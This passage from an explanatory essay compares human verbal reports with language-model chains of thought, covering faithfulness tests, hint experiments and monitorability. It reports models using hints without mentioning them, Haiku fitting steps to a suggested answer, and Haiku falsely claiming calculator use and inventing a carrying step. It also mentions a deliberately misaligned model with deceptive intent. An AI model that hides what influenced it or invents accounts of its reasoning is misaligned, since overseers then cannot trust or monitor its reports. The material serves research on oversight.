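The psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to and holding in short-term memory, but not a step that never entered it, such as how they recognised a shape. If an experimenter asks about such a step, people have to infer an answer.

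Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can often describe intermediate results, such as the carried 4 in 47 × 36, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

Ericsson and Simon cite strong evidence supporting the reports people give during a slow task. In a 1963 card-sorting study by Dulany and O'Connell, participants stated their rule on each trial and then put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another study, the reasons people gave for their placements matched what they did on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Agreement doesn't prove that the stated rule guided the action, since one hidden process could produce both, but that process would have to produce matching words tens of thousands of times.

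Ericsson and Simon also objected that many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were about information participants had never had. They argued that a person who saw the stockings in only one order had no memory of a comparison that could reveal the effect of position. Other questions gave people enough background to guess a plausible reason, or came so late that the relevant memory had probably faded. Ericsson and Simon conceded that nobody had yet tested their own model on the kinds of judgement Nisbett and Wilson studied.

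Practice makes thinking harder to report. In a 1966 experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learned pairs of items using linking words from earlier lists, and most could report the links. A group that practised the list ten more times reported the links significantly less often, presumably because they recalled each pair directly.

Haiku answered 36 + 59 without writing any working and explained the answer only afterwards. Ericsson and Simon would expect a person who did this to infer an explanation. A chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud because the model writes it before the answer. But it is also model output, so it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

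### How a chain of thought can relate to an answer

The text may *carry* the computation, in which case the model gets its answer from what it has written. It may merely *accompany* a computation that would have produced the same answer anyway. Or it may *rationalise* an answer that the model already favours, using steps that it has fitted to that answer. Each relation suggests a test:

| Relation | What the researcher does | Result if the relation holds |
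|---|---|---|
| The text carries the computation | Changes an intermediate result and lets the model continue | The answer changes to match |
| The text accompanies the computation | Cuts the chain short and asks for the answer | The answer stays the same |
| The text rationalises the answer | Suggests different answers in the prompt | The steps change to reach the suggested answer |

Suppose a model has written 282 as the first row of 47 × 36. If a researcher changes the 282 to 292 and the model finishes with 1,702, it is using the text. If it still gives 1,692, it may be ignoring the text, or it may have corrected the mistake. Replacing all the written steps with meaningless filler shows whether the model needs their content or only the extra computation that comes with producing more text. Rewording the steps without changing their meaning shows whether the model depends on anything besides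 that meaning.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried several of these tests on Claude models in 2023. The models' answers to algebra problems depended heavily on the written steps, but their answers to easy science questions hardly depended on them at all. *Faithfulness* is how closely the written steps match the model's actual process. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the chain as well as on the model.

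A single chain of reasoning can both carry a computation and rationalise an answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, adding that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine directly, but it gave the value as 0.8, which makes the product 4. The attribution graph indicates that it got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5.

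The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76, so 0.8 might have been a reasonable estimate. But when the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's steps consistently led to those. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Haiku always computed the square root of 64 as 8, whatever answer they suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku may still have used the written 0.8 to get its final answer. An editing test could therefore show that the text mattered without revealing that Haiku had chosen 0.8 to fit the hint.

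When given the cosine problem without a hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that Haiku was probably guessing, though they couldn't rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

### Hints that models don't mention

Most tests of faithfulness change something in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it, rather than tracing circuits. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D. When a cue changed the answer, they checked whether the model described the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Reasoning models based on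 Qwen-2.5 and Gemini 2 also described cues much more reliably than ordinary models such as GPT-4o. A further experiment suggested that training a model with *reward models*, which score its responses, makes it less likely to mention a cue.

Also in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with several kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Both models failed to mention most of the hints they used. How often a model acknowledges hints can depend heavily on the kind of hint. In Cornish and Rogers's *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so an average over both kinds would be a poor estimate of either rate.

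These percentages also share a problem with the experiment on word pairs. Suppose a model changes its answer to D on 5% of questions when it answers them again without a cue, and on 25% when a cue favours D. A fifth of the changes seen with the cue would then have happened without it, and the model would be right not to mention the cue in those cases.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might argue for "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and argue for "yes" again when the question swaps the two rivers. Both arguments may look sensible, but together they can't reflect a consistent judgement about the lengths. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely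 faithful.

### Problems too hard to solve silently

A model doesn't need to write out any reasoning to use a hint that gives the answer. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind and, separately, researchers at the evaluation organisation METR tried hints that required a calculation. The models usually wrote out the calculation, which revealed that they were using the hint. METR's researchers argued that a chain of thought can be highly informative even when it fails the standard tests of faithfulness.

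This fits the theory of why written steps add computing power, which implies that a model has to pass some intermediate results through the text on a hard enough problem. However, people may not be able to recognise those results, because a model could in principle use ordinary words as a code. Rewording the steps would disrupt such a code if it depended on the exact words.

Hard problems also don't force a model to write down why it argues for a particular answer. A model might need many written steps to construct an argument for D, but none to adopt D because a professor favours it. Its text could then carry a long computation and still omit the professor's influence.

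Some researchers distinguish faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well a reader can use a model's stated reasoning to detect what matters about its behaviour. *Lie to Me* reports that a model can seem faithful but be hard to monitor if it omits key factors, and that monitorability varies sharply between model families. Ericsson and Simon quote a similar point about people from the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote in 1945 that a record of someone's thinking is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out.

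Anthropic's 2026 research on the J-space includes examples of models stating what influenced them and of models leaving it out. In the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote that the situation seemed artificial, and this belief affected its behaviour. In another case, quoted by Dehaene and Naccache, researchers had deliberately misaligned a model. Its J-space contained a representation of deceptive intent when it committed to a response, although nothing on the surface of the prompt suggested it. Written reasoning can therefore reveal some of what affects a model, but someone reading only the text can't tell what is missing.

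### Trace, summary or invention

When a pupil adds 36 and 59 on paper, the written steps "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9" can be a *trace* of the computation. Each step produces a result that the next one uses, so changing one step changes the later ones according to the rules of addition.

"Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is better described as a summary of how Haiku names the capital than as a full account. It leaves out hundreds of features and the more direct paths from Dallas to Austin, but it correctly predicts that replacing Texas with California inside the model will change the answer to Sacramento. A summary is useful as long as the parts it omits don't affect the answer to the question we are asking.

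Haiku's explanation of how it did the addition includes carrying a 1, but researchers found nothing in the computation that corresponds to this step. As far as the graph shows, the explanation is invented. It would still convince someone who doubted that the sum was 95, because an argument can justify an answer even if it didn't produce it.

These accounts can read alike. In the experiment with faces, three raters scored the participants' reasons without knowing which choices the experimenters had swapped. On average, they found the reasons for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices.

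A computer's step-by-step log can consist of explicit symbols and still not record how the program got its answer. A program could look up the sum 95 in a table and then print steps it never performed, such as carrying the 1. We can trust the log of an ordinary symbolic program because we can read its code and see that it prints each line as it carries out that step. With a person or a neural network, we have to use experiments to establish how the stated steps relate to the process that produced the answer.
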